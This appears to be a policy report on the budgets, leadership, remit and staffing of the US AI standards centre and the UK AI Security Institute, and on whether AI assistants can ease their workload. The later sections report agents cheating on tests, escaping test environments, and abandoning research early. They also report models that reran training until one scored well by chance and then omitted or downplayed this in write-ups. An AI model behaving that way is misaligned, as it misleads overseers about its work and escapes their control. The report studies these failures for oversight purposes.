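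| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Loan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | | $10 million |
| 2025 | $10 million | About $5 million | About $15 million |
| 2026 | $10 million | About $5 million | About $15 million |
| 2027, president's request | $27 million | | $27 million |
| 2027, under the stopgap law | $10 million a year | | $10 million a year |

The 2027 request consists of $11 million to continue existing work and $16 million to test advanced models faster, evaluate Chinese ones, and study AI progress at home and abroad. The White House drew it up before Mythos and GPT-5.5 came out.

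Congress has not decided on the request. On 1 September the House approved a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds the government until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Trapnell (2026) wrote in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* on 30 November that neither chamber had finished its regular spending bills, and that Congress would most likely pass another stopgap lasting until February or March. Without one, federal agencies would face their third funding lapse of the year.

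The committees' drafts show little about how much money the centre might get. A summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats lists $725 million for NIST's research account, excluding local projects. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms.

A stopgap keeps most programmes at their existing funding level and leaves out money for new ones (Rosenberg 2026, *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding*). This is probably a cut for the centre. The loan covered only 2025 and 2026, so unless some of it is left over, the centre's annual funding has fallen by a third, from about $15 million to $10 million, in the months after the attack on Hugging Face.

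Late money is also hard to use. If the stopgaps lasted until the end of March and Congress then granted the full $27 million, the centre would have spent about $5 million and have $22 million left for the second half of the year. If it approved a new post on 1 April and hiring took the average 101 days, the new employee would start around 11 July, less than three months before the fiscal year ended. The centre could spend the money sensibly only if Congress let it carry some over. In the meantime, it has to recruit without knowing its budget for the year. The UK institute has £360 million over several years, so it can plan further ahead.

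The main benefit of Obernolte's bill would be to give the centre a legal basis, which would make it harder for a future administration to close it. The bill would help less with funding. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June, and it authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported Obernolte's withdrawn amendment to raise this to $100 million. But Congress would still have to provide any authorised money each year in a separate law.

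### How IFP turns tasks into dollars

IFP based its estimate on the centre's official tasks, which it sorted into four groups. It asked people at leading testing organisations how many staff each task would need, and compared their answers with staffing at bodies such as the UK institute. The four groups would cost $52 million a year, almost half of it for developing tests and standards. Another $32 million would cover leadership, support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing.

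The $350,000 that IFP allows for each employee is the top ordinary federal salary multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs. IFP adds 10% for further overheads. It then adds 10% of that subtotal for contracts and grants, and 8% for computing. The whole calculation is therefore

annual cost = people × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18

or about $454,000 per person. Dividing a budget by that figure gives the number of people it can support:

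| | 2026 appropriation | Limited centre | Full centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million | $26 million | $84 million |
| People | 22 | 57 | 185 |
| Staff cost | $7.7 million | $20.0 million | $64.7 million |
| Other overheads | $0.8 million | $2.0 million | $6.5 million |
| Contracts and grants | $0.8 million | $2.2 million | $7.1 million |
| Computing | $0.7 million | $1.8 million | $5.7 million |

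The president's $27 million would pay for about 59 people, and the $20 million in Obernolte's bill for about 44.

British spending is similar. The UK institute has about 200 staff and a budget of roughly $80 million, or $400,000 per person. This is only a weak check on IFP's figures, because IFP used British staffing levels to produce them.

### How far to trust the estimate

Some of IFP's assumptions have little effect on its estimate. It applies one salary to everybody, which it admits overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. It also adds 10% for overheads, which may count some costs twice, because the 1.8 multiplier comes from NIST's accounts and already includes most of what NIST spends on running itself. Without the extra 10%, $10 million would pay for 24 people instead of 22.

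The allowance for computing matters more. At 8%, a centre with $10 million would have less than $700,000 a year to spend on computing. The UK institute has found that agents look more capable when testers give them more computing power. If computing needed 40% of the subtotal, $10 million would support only 17 people and $84 million about 145. Free credits or access from developers could lower the cost, but the centre would then depend more on the companies it tests.

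IFP also notes that the AI Action Plan, the source of most of the tasks, lists only what agencies "should" do, which doesn't bind them. The $84 million is therefore the estimated cost of tasks that agencies aren't required to complete. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI testing as Britain does. That figure is less useful, because testing a model costs about the same regardless of the size of the government doing it.

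The centre could not use $84 million straight away. On the last section's assumptions, the interviews and training needed to grow from 25 people to 185 in a year would take more than 80% of the existing staff's time, while growing to 59 would take about 20%. The president's request is therefore close to what the centre could absorb in one year, and the full $84 million would take several.

This supports the view that money is the main limit on the centre's next stage of growth. The centre could more than double its staff before training became a tighter limit than funding, but it can't do that on $10 million.

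The administration could find some of the money itself. IFP points out that NIST's research account holds about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of which managers can move between projects. Funding the $16 million increase in the president's request would take about 2% of that flexible money. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, and other agencies could pay the centre to run evaluations for them. Congress's "up to" wording may prevent NIST from moving the money, but it probably doesn't affect the other options. In November ABC News still reported the centre's budget as $10 million a year, so the shortage seems to reflect the administration's priorities as well as delay in Congress.

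### Changes at the top

In early 2025, NIST dismissed dozens of employees who were still on probation, which usually lasts one or two years for federal staff. Governments can make such cuts easily because new employees have fewer protections, but the cuts are especially damaging to a young organisation, where most people are new. NIST's AI safety institute was then little more than a year old. It is unclear how many of the dismissed employees worked there. Each dismissal also wastes the time that colleagues spent on interviews and training.

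The centre then went through two directors in 2026. In April the administration hired one and fired him within days. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Arvind Raman, director of NIST since 30 June, became the centre's acting director. A Commerce Department official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent director.

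If the official was right, Fall's departure was less of a crisis than it looked, and the administration planned only a few months of leadership for the centre in the year of Mythos and the Hugging Face attack.

The harm done by leadership turnover is hard to measure. A director decides which models to test, negotiates with developers and persuades experts to accept a much lower salary than a company would pay. Raman has to do this while running all of NIST, which has a budget of $1.85 billion. A candidate who joins the centre now can't know who will be in charge in six months. But the UK institute also changed leaders in 2026 and continued to publish. It has perhaps eight times as many staff, so more senior people could keep the work going.

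### The end of public reports

In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on models. A budget cut can't explain it, because the centre had about the same amount of money in 2026 as in 2025. A heavier workload might be part of the reason, since someone has to prepare each report for the public.

Secrecy seems a more likely explanation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a classified process for assessing the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order came about two months before Congress asked its questions, so the timing fits. But the White House did not answer ABC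 News' specific questions about the centre, and this explanation is a guess.

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to do the same. The UK institute keeps much of its research private too, but it publishes its main findings on important models. ABC News compares the centre with the American car safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results.

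The centre's silence probably makes its other problems worse. Many senior researchers want to publish, and the centre can't make up for a ban on publishing with a higher salary. Its supporters in Congress also have less to show colleagues who doubt that it needs $27 million. Outsiders can't tell whether the centre is testing as many models as before without saying so, or testing fewer.

### Closer to the White House

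In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the technology news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time it went through two directors. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

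ABC News gave a slightly different account in November. Two former officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the same arrangement or a looser one. If three people do move, they would be at least a tenth of the centre's staff, and they are probably among those best able to train newcomers.

Critics worry that the White House could politicise judgements about cyberattacks or biological weapons, or soften findings that would embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who serve the public. The administration's policy gives some grounds for the worry. In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety agreement, and the administration has not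 said how it will monitor them. If the centre found that a company had broken the agreement, its officials would have to tell a White House that had chosen to trust the companies. These concerns are so far hypothetical, but without public reports an altered finding would be very hard to spot.

Defenders of the move expect it to give the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. Britain offers some support for this, since the UK institute's first director came from the prime minister's office, its present directors write directly to the prime minister, and its budget is about eight times the American centre's. But the British government published the directors' November letter the day after it was dated, so anyone could compare their advice with what the prime minister said. The American centre has moved closer to the president while publishing less.

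There is little sign yet that closeness has brought money. On 23 November the White House sent Congress a 12-page list of programmes that should get extra money or special treatment in the next stopgap. Rosenberg's account of the list includes $5 billion for missile defence and $2 billion for NASA's return to the moon, but nothing for the centre. The smallest sum Rosenberg mentions is $70 million, so the account could have left out a request for $16 million. The president's request for 2028 will be a fairer test, because the White House will have had time to include what the centre needs.

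The new arrangement could also increase the centre's workload. Its staff already answer to Raman and Lutnick, and Kratsios and Cairncross can now ask for work too. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy across the government. With about 25 people, the centre will find it hard to refuse any of them, especially without a permanent director to argue its case.

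### Seventeen days without new models

American politics can also reduce the capacity of an institute that the United States doesn't fund. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. The UK institute kept its staff, budget and computers, but for a time it had fewer new models to test.

The official reason is to secure American systems first. That makes sense for a model that can find weaknesses in software, because every additional organisation with access is another possible source of leaks. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter justification, "Because they're American companies".

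Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count of 17 days runs from 24 September, when Politico revealed the request, to 11 October, when the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it. The interruption itself may have been longer, since Kelly says Anthropic had already withheld another model in the preceding weeks.

The interruption probably did only modest harm this time. The institute's own incident had paused some of its tests until at least 1 October, so it could not have run them in the first week anyway. It also published its results on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, during the interruption. The delay would have done more harm in a month like April, when the institute published on Mythos within six days.

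If the same policy were extended, British testing would depend on American capacity. The White House had asked the companies to wait until US agencies finished their own reviews, and the US centre, which does some of that work, has about 25 people. British testers would have to wait longer if the United States employed fewer people to review models. Under the June executive order, the government can ask a participating developer for up to 30 days' access to certain models before selected companies get them. If the UK institute had to wait the full period, it would receive a model no earlier than those companies did.

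Developers can again share models with the institute without upsetting the administration, as The Straits Times reported. But the pressure not to share could return, and a British law requiring them to share would not remove it. A company given conflicting instructions by the two governments might well obey its home government.

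## What happens when the remit changes or widens

Governments decide what an institute works on as well as what it can spend, and the British and American governments have both changed their instructions since 2023. Britain narrowed its institute's remit in February 2025, when it dropped bias and freedom of speech. Four months later, the Trump administration redirected the US centre towards innovation, adoption of AI and competition with China. British ministers have since given their institute a series of new tasks. Many small tasks can cause mission drift, in which a body's effort moves away from its original purpose without anyone having decided that it should.

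### Britain drops bias

The British government's stated aim in founding the institute was to "explore all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI (quoted in eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*). Fifteen months later, the government announced the new name and narrower focus in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

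In his letter to the Commons science committee, Kyle wrote that AI systems had steadily improved over the previous 18 months in ways that matter to national security. He also thought the public expected a body like this to concentrate on serious risks. He wrote that other parts of his department dealt with bias, through work on AI assurance and a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge, but a grant competition can't test an unreleased model.

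The same announcement narrowed the institute's remit on paper but probably increased its workload. It added a new team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse of AI, and Kyle instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. According to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push*, the institute was soon advertising for staff for the new team, including an engineer to study how AI agents could help criminals.

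Kyle also kept one broad subject in the remit, the possibility that models could cause harm without anyone misusing them. This worry was mostly theoretical in February 2025, but by July 2026 agents were breaking into real organisations.

### The US centre gets new goals

The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the renamed American body as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick's stated reason, quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk, was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He still wanted the centre to test models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), it would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and investigate foreign influence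 through adversaries' AI systems. In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness.

The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025 and, by NIST's count, gave the centre 17 tasks in areas such as security research, national security tests, global competition in AI, measurement science and coordination between agencies. (Mahmood counts 15 in the same plan, so the total depends on how one divides them.) In its March 2026 presentation, NIST gave the centre five focus areas, three of which concern adoption or competition: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging its use abroad, and tracking the contest with China. The other two are deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries.

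The centre still tests AI models for dangerous abilities in biology, but it now also holds online roundtables about what stops hospitals, banks and schools from adopting AI. Its official duties, as NIST lists them, also include representing the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This is diplomatic work, at which a small technical staff has no special advantage.

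Some of the redirected work takes very little away from the centre's old purpose, though. Its automated attack system works on both American and Chinese models, so engineers who run it on a Chinese model learn things they can use on the next American one. They learn much less about testing from a roundtable on AI in schools.

The autumn 2026 renaming changed less than the new name suggests. According to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026), the whole federal government replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term some experts call more aspirational than accurate. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* still cites the same seventeen tasks.

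### Tasks that pile up

The British institute's success has brought it more to do. After it tested Mythos in April 2026, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many other countries wanted to learn from it. She promised that in July Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In the autumn the institute took on the work on technical standards, agent incidents and helping other countries. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office also offered AI companies the institute's help with independent evaluation. The institute then had about two weeks to publish its details of the new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, due in mid-December.

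The institute's remit may widen further. Muncaster reported that Narayan, the AI minister, said Britain could extend the institute's expertise into AI verification, the young field of checking that AI systems follow rules and safety standards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute also support British assurance firms. This support would add more work, but they argue that no other public body is better placed to do it.

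These requests accumulate because each makes sense by itself. Somebody who has tested 30 models is the obvious person to write best-practice guidance, advise another government or judge an assurance firm. All the tasks therefore fall on the same few experts, and no minister seems to have named anything the institute should drop in exchange.

Two things limit AISI's workload. AISI says it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, so it should not have to enforce them. Ministers have also given some AI work to other bodies. Muncaster reports, for example, that the Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran the hackathons that used advanced models to find more than 400 flaws in public sector software.

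The Budget committed another £500 million to testing advanced AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much of this the institute will get, and the total may include the £120 million that the Treasury had already promised.

### Effort follows what others can count

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) why an added task can do harm beyond the time it takes. They studied an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer rewards the measured tasks more strongly, the employee shifts effort to them from the others. If the unmeasured work matters enough, a flat salary can be better than a bonus.

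In a simplified example, a team has 100 working days a month to divide between testing models, which produces reports, and searching for dangers nobody has thought of yet, which usually produces nothing to show a minister. The results of each task grow with the square root of the days spent on it, so each extra day adds less than the one before, and the results of both are equally valuable to the public. The best division is then 50 days each.

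Now suppose that the team's director gets twice as much credit for test results as for the search. With x days on tests, the director's total credit is

credit = 2√x + √(100 − x)

which is highest at x = 80. The last column of the table adds workshops on AI adoption, which are easy to count and also earn double credit.

| | Equal credit | Tests earn double | Workshops added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days on tests | 50 | 80 | 44 |
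| Days on workshops | | | 44 |
| Days on the search | 50 | 20 | 11 |
| Results of tests (index) | 100 | 126 | 94 |
| Results of the search (index) | 100 | 63 | 47 |

When tests earn double credit, their results rise by 26%, but the total value of the two tasks falls by 5%. Anyone who read only the reports would think the team had improved. Once the workshops begin, the results of the search are less than half what they were at the start.

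Institute staff earn salaries, with no bonus for each report, so the theory applies to them only loosely. But their directors still depend on ministers and legislators for money and attention, and testing Mythos within six days brings them more of both than spending a month rechecking old safety decisions. Many of the British institute's staff, however, gave up far higher pay to work there. They probably care about the unmeasured work for its own sake, which would weaken the effect.

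The available counts are also poor measures of the institutes' work. The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time Chris Fall was its director, according to CDO Magazine, while the British institute had tested more than 30 models by July 2026. The US centre has perhaps a quarter as many technical staff, but they are unlikely to be several times as productive. One model can go through several evaluations, and an evaluation can mean an afternoon of automated questions or weeks of attacks by experts.

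### More policies than people to carry them out

*Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap* (Adam, Hurka and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when governments keep adding tasks over decades. It counts a country's policies by what each one targets, such as exhaust fumes, and the instrument it uses, such as a limit or a tax. Politicians answer public demands with new policies, but they rarely abolish old ones because doing so brings little credit and annoys the people who benefited.

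Governments add policies faster than they add the staff to carry them out. Fernández-i-Marín, Knill and colleagues (2024), in *Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities*, examined social and environmental policy in 21 rich countries over more than 40 years. They found that democratic governments produce more policies than they can effectively implement. The gap was smaller where the people who wrote policies also helped carry them out, and where the agencies carrying them out could easily make their concerns heard.

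Overloaded agencies do some tasks properly and others late, superficially or not at all. *How Policy Growth Affects Policy Implementation* (Knill, Steinebach and Zink, 2024) calls this policy triage. An agency is more likely to do it if politicians can blame the agency for the failures, if it has no good way to get more resources, and if its staff can't or won't make up the difference with extra effort.

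On these criteria the British institute is fairly safe. Its directors write to the prime minister, its budget is growing and its staff are committed. The US centre looks more exposed, with no permanent director and a budget stuck at $10 million. Its informal reporting line to the White House might at least let it explain what it can't do.

This research mostly concerns agencies that apply laws to thousands of firms or families, year after year. An AI safety institute has no such caseload and can more easily end one of its projects. It is also too young to have collected many obsolete duties. The warning about ministers who add duties and never remove them does apply, and the British institute's list of tasks in 2026 is a small example.

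### Has other work displaced safety work?

Neither institute publishes how its staff divided their time before and after each change, which would allow a direct test, and there seems to be no count of either one's job advertisements by subject. The best substitute is the blog of Britain's AI Security Institute. The table sorts its posts by title and summary, with rounded percentages.

| Main subject | Before the renaming (25 posts) | After it, to 26 October 2026 (72 posts) |
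|---|---|---|
| Effects on people and society, including persuasion and work | 2 (8%) | 7 (10%) |
| Crime, including fraud and child abuse images | 0 | 3 (4%) |
| Models' ability to attack or defend computer systems | 1 (4%) | 9 (13%) |
| Everything else, including safeguards and test methods | 22 (88%) | 53 (74%) |

No title in either period mentions bias. The institute did include bias in some early demonstrations, but it seems to have done little work on the subject before dropping it. This supports its then chair, Ian Hogarth, who said when the name changed that the focus had been on security from the start. It also means the order can't have freed much time for anything else.

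Research on social effects continued, and its share of the institute's posts stayed about the same. Seven weeks after the renaming, the institute announced 20 grants for work on society's resilience to AI. It later studied how voters use chatbots, and in December 2025 it published an experiment on AI persuasion in *Science*. Nearly 77,000 people took part, and the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The experiment is close to the research on false information that critics feared the institute would abandon.

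All nine of the later posts on cyber abilities date from 2026, a year or more after the name change. Better models are a more likely cause of the growth in these posts than the change of remit.

The blog gives little sign that added tasks have crowded out tests either. The institute published the promised work on evaluation practice in July 2026, the same month as at least five other posts. But its staff had been growing, so it could have published more than before and still less than it would have without the added tasks.

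A count of posts also leaves out the tasks that the multitask model predicts will suffer. The institute's own incident in July came after staff failed to revisit an old decision about internet access. Nobody outside the institute would have noticed whether they had done so on time. There is no evidence that extra tasks caused the delay, but this is the kind of work that extra tasks would displace first.

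The American record is thinner. Testing continued after the redirection. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced pre-release tests with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the centre's national security taskforce had members from more than 10 agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. The centre also kept recruiting for safety skills. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) lists software engineers, AI researchers, biologists and experts in cyber security, biosecurity and measurement. The list includes no specialists in trade or in how businesses adopt technology. If the technical staff are mostly testers, however, they may also have to organise the roundtables.

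The centre's published assessments show the redirection more clearly. In late 2024 the American institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The later assessments that NIST and the British institute list under the centre's name cover Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The centre still tests American models in private, but the public now learns more from it about weaknesses in Chinese models than in the American models that most Americans use.

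There is much better evidence of displacement at the FBI, an older and larger body, which moved agents from ordinary crime to counterterrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization Efforts*, a 2005 report by the Justice Department's inspector general, found that the FBI opened 34,451 criminal cases in fiscal year 2004, 45% fewer than the 62,782 it opened in 2000. The FBI made this change deliberately and on a huge scale, so it is a poor guide to how much work one extra workshop would displace. But it does show how much of the old work can disappear when a new priority draws on the same people.

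It is therefore plausible that other work displaces safety work, but this is unproven for the AI institutes. It is most likely at the US centre, which has about 25 people and can't set up a separate adoption team without taking a noticeable share of its testers.

### What a broader remit can bring

Extra tasks can also protect a body's original work. In early 2025 the American institute faced an administration that distrusted the word "safety". A year after the redirection, both the president and a House committee wanted to give the centre more money. Its usefulness to industry and in competing with China probably helped, although the shock of Mythos might have won it support anyway. If the centre would otherwise have been closed, spending some hours on roundtables was worthwhile.

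Britain's experience suggests that a narrow technical skill, as well as a broad remit, can win an institute support. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, called the institute "a global asset" in November and credited his Conservative predecessor Sunak with founding it, according to the transcript Byrne published. Foreign governments became interested because of the Mythos test. In both cases the institute's technical skill attracted the support, which then led to wider tasks.

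Broad work may also reveal new harms earlier. If the centre took Lutnick's phrase "demonstrable risks" literally, it would exclude any danger that nobody has yet demonstrated. In practice it has studied how agents cheat on tests, an early sign of models that ignore their instructions. In March 2026 the British institute published a benchmark for agents that try to break out of a closed test environment, four months before OpenAI's agents escaped theirs. Although the institute had spotted the danger early, it failed to prevent an incident of its own that July.

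The effect on public trust is harder to judge, because neither Kyle nor his critics have offered a survey of public opinion of the institute from before and after the change.

Australia has divided the work between two bodies. Its AI Safety Institute studies the capabilities, risks and harms of AI and advises agencies and regulators, while a separate National AI Centre leads the government's dealings with industry and the public. Holmström and Milgrom recommended that employers divide jobs in a similar way, giving easily measured tasks to one person and hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that the easily measured tasks cannot draw effort from the others. Australia's testers gain nothing from high attendance at AI adoption workshops, because they don't run them.

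The Australian institute opened in 2026, so there are no results yet to compare with the American ones. Two bodies also need two sets of managers and have to share what they learn. A company that reports a strange fault to the National AI Centre helps the testers only if somebody passes the report on. For a government with about 25 AI specialists, a second organisation would be hard to justify. It could get part of the benefit of separation by giving the adoption work to staff who don't test models, and by asking for a list of the work that will stop each time it adds a task.

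## Whether AI assistants can make up for missing staff and slow procedures

Government trials of AI assistants on ordinary office work provide some evidence of how much staff time the tools save. Most of the figures are users' own estimates, and the tools date from 2024 or early 2025.

### What government trials found

Britain's largest trial gave 20,000 employees of 12 public bodies, including the UK institute's parent department, a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot adds a chatbot to programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The trial ran from 30 September to 31 December 2024. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), the 7,115 people who answered its survey reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day.

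The reported time saving is about 6% of a 7.4-hour working day. Respondents picked a band, from less than five minutes to more than an hour, and the Government Digital Service averaged the midpoints. It did not time the work or include a comparison group of staff without the tool. Policy staff found Copilot weak on nuance and on sources that contradicted one another, so it may also struggle to interpret test results.

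In November 2024, 300 staff at the Department for Business and Trade, which had 1,000 Copilot licences, kept a one-week diary of the tasks they did with the tool and guessed how long each would have taken without it. According to the department's report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), Copilot seemed to save 1.6 hours each time staff summarised research and 2 hours each time they analysed data. The savings fell to 0.8 and 0.6 hours once analysts counted as lost the time spent on output that nobody used and on tasks that staff did only because they had Copilot.

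The department also timed 11 people on set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst then gave each result a mark out of five without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 13 | 42 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 8 | 8 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making slides | 11 | 19 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
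| Analysing data in Excel | 25 | 21 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the last row gives reason to doubt the time savings recorded in the diaries. Staff believed that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, yet in the timed sessions its users were slower and less accurate. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, although it had not set out to collect much data on this.

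The most recent British evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, came out in January 2026 but covers a trial that ran from October 2024 to March 2025. The department compared 1,716 users with 2,535 non-users, adjusted for differences such as job and enthusiasm for AI, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. The comparison with non-users makes this figure more credible than the 26-minute estimate. But licences went to volunteers and people whose colleagues had nominated them, and the department relied on what staff reported. All three British results also concern the same tool in roughly the same months, so they are weaker evidence than three independent tests would be.

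Australia's federal government ran an earlier trial of Copilot from January to June 2024, with more than 5,700 licences. About 65% of managers noticed higher productivity in their teams, but checking and correcting the output reduced the gain. In one survey, 61% of managers could not confidently tell which work Copilot had produced.

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) has a stronger design. It reports a randomised trial at the Central Bank of Ireland, in which 143 staff answered questions about complex documents and analysed data. The researchers registered their plans in advance and measured performance directly. They found that AI could improve performance significantly, but the gain depended on the task.

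A British trial of coding assistants involved the work closest to that of the institutes' engineers. More than 1,000 technical staff in 50 public bodies used tools from Microsoft and Google between November 2024 and February 2025, according to ITPro's *UK government programmers trialed AI coding assistants from Microsoft, GitHub, and Google* (2025). *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (Markson, 2025) reports a saving of 56 minutes a day.

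Fifty-six minutes is about an eighth of the working day. If the UK institute's 100 or so technical staff each saved that much, the institute would gain the equivalent of about 12 engineers, as many as it has typically added in four months. In the earlier queue example, adding an eighth to the capacity of a team that was 90% busy cut the wait by more than half. The gain would be smaller if staff overestimated the saving or spent the time on something other than the queue.

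All these trials used models that are now badly out of date, so their figures are a poor guide to what current tools can do. No government seems to have published a comparable trial of a 2026 model. The difference between what users believed and what the department measured is more likely to hold for current tools, because it concerns how people judge their own time.

### What AI already does in evaluations

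Both main institutes already automate the search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards. But staff still choose which dangers to look for, and someone with the right training has to judge whether a recipe from the model would work.

Reading transcripts, which record everything an agent wrote and did during a test, takes far more time. One evaluation of agents doing AI research generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If that were all ordinary prose, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about four months of full-time work to read it.

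In October, the UK's AI Security Institute released a free tool for this, described in *Transect* (2026). Language models label what an agent was doing at each stage of a run. The tool then puts the labels on a timeline with the agent's actions and token use, and a reviewer can go from any label to the passage behind it. For the 13-million-token run, the timeline showed a pattern that no reader could have found quickly in the raw text: the agents had spent most of their effort on routine operations and on writing their paper, with little sign of sustained work on new hypotheses.

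The AI Security Institute warns that the labels can be wrong or misleading, so reviewers have to check the passages. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) add in *Transect* that an analyst who can choose the model, the instructions and the list of labels has many ways to get a different result from the same transcript, which makes the analysis hard for others to repeat or audit. The tool reduces this problem by storing the task description and the labels in a file that others can reuse.

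Agents can also write much of the code for a test. In a study of two research projects, discussed below, agents did all the engineering without human help. This should save the institutes a good deal of labour, since they have to keep replacing tests that have become too easy.

The UK's AISI added live monitoring of test runs after the incident it disclosed in August. Software suits this job because a person cannot watch more than a hundred runs at once. But an alarm is useful only if somebody has the authority to stop the run. The improvements AISI announced on 1 October also covered how its teams make decisions about risk during evaluations, and monitoring software cannot make those decisions for them.

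### How far agents can do the research themselves

An evaluator also has to decide what to test next, notice when the test set-up has produced a misleading result, and know when the evidence is good enough. AI agents are much worse at these tasks than at writing code.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), six of whom work at the UK institute, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, extra computing for experiments, and internet access. The scientists who had written the original papers graded the results as conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

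The agents proposed sensible ideas, similar to those of the original scientists, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the resulting failures as substantive findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and left more than half of the credit unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

These faults would be dangerous in a safety test. If an agent gives up early and reports that a model could not carry out an attack, the result is reassuring but the test was weak. Agents look less capable when they use less computing power, so an AI assistant that left half its budget unused could easily understate a danger.

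This study is limited evidence because it covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. But it is encouraging for the institutes that AI reviewers found many of the faults in the agents' drafts that the scientists later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of fixing the research. An institute might therefore get more from an assistant that criticises a human's draft than from one that writes the report.

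Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found similar weaknesses in a different kind of test. Their research group, Epoch AI, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not improve performance.

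Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left it out. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to carefully check all the research, which removes part of the reason for using AI.

Epoch AI also tried to automate its own staff's work, which includes data analysis, graphic design and planning research. It is a small expert organisation that studies AI, so its work resembles an institute's more than most office work does. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked the output by the standards they apply to colleagues. The best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

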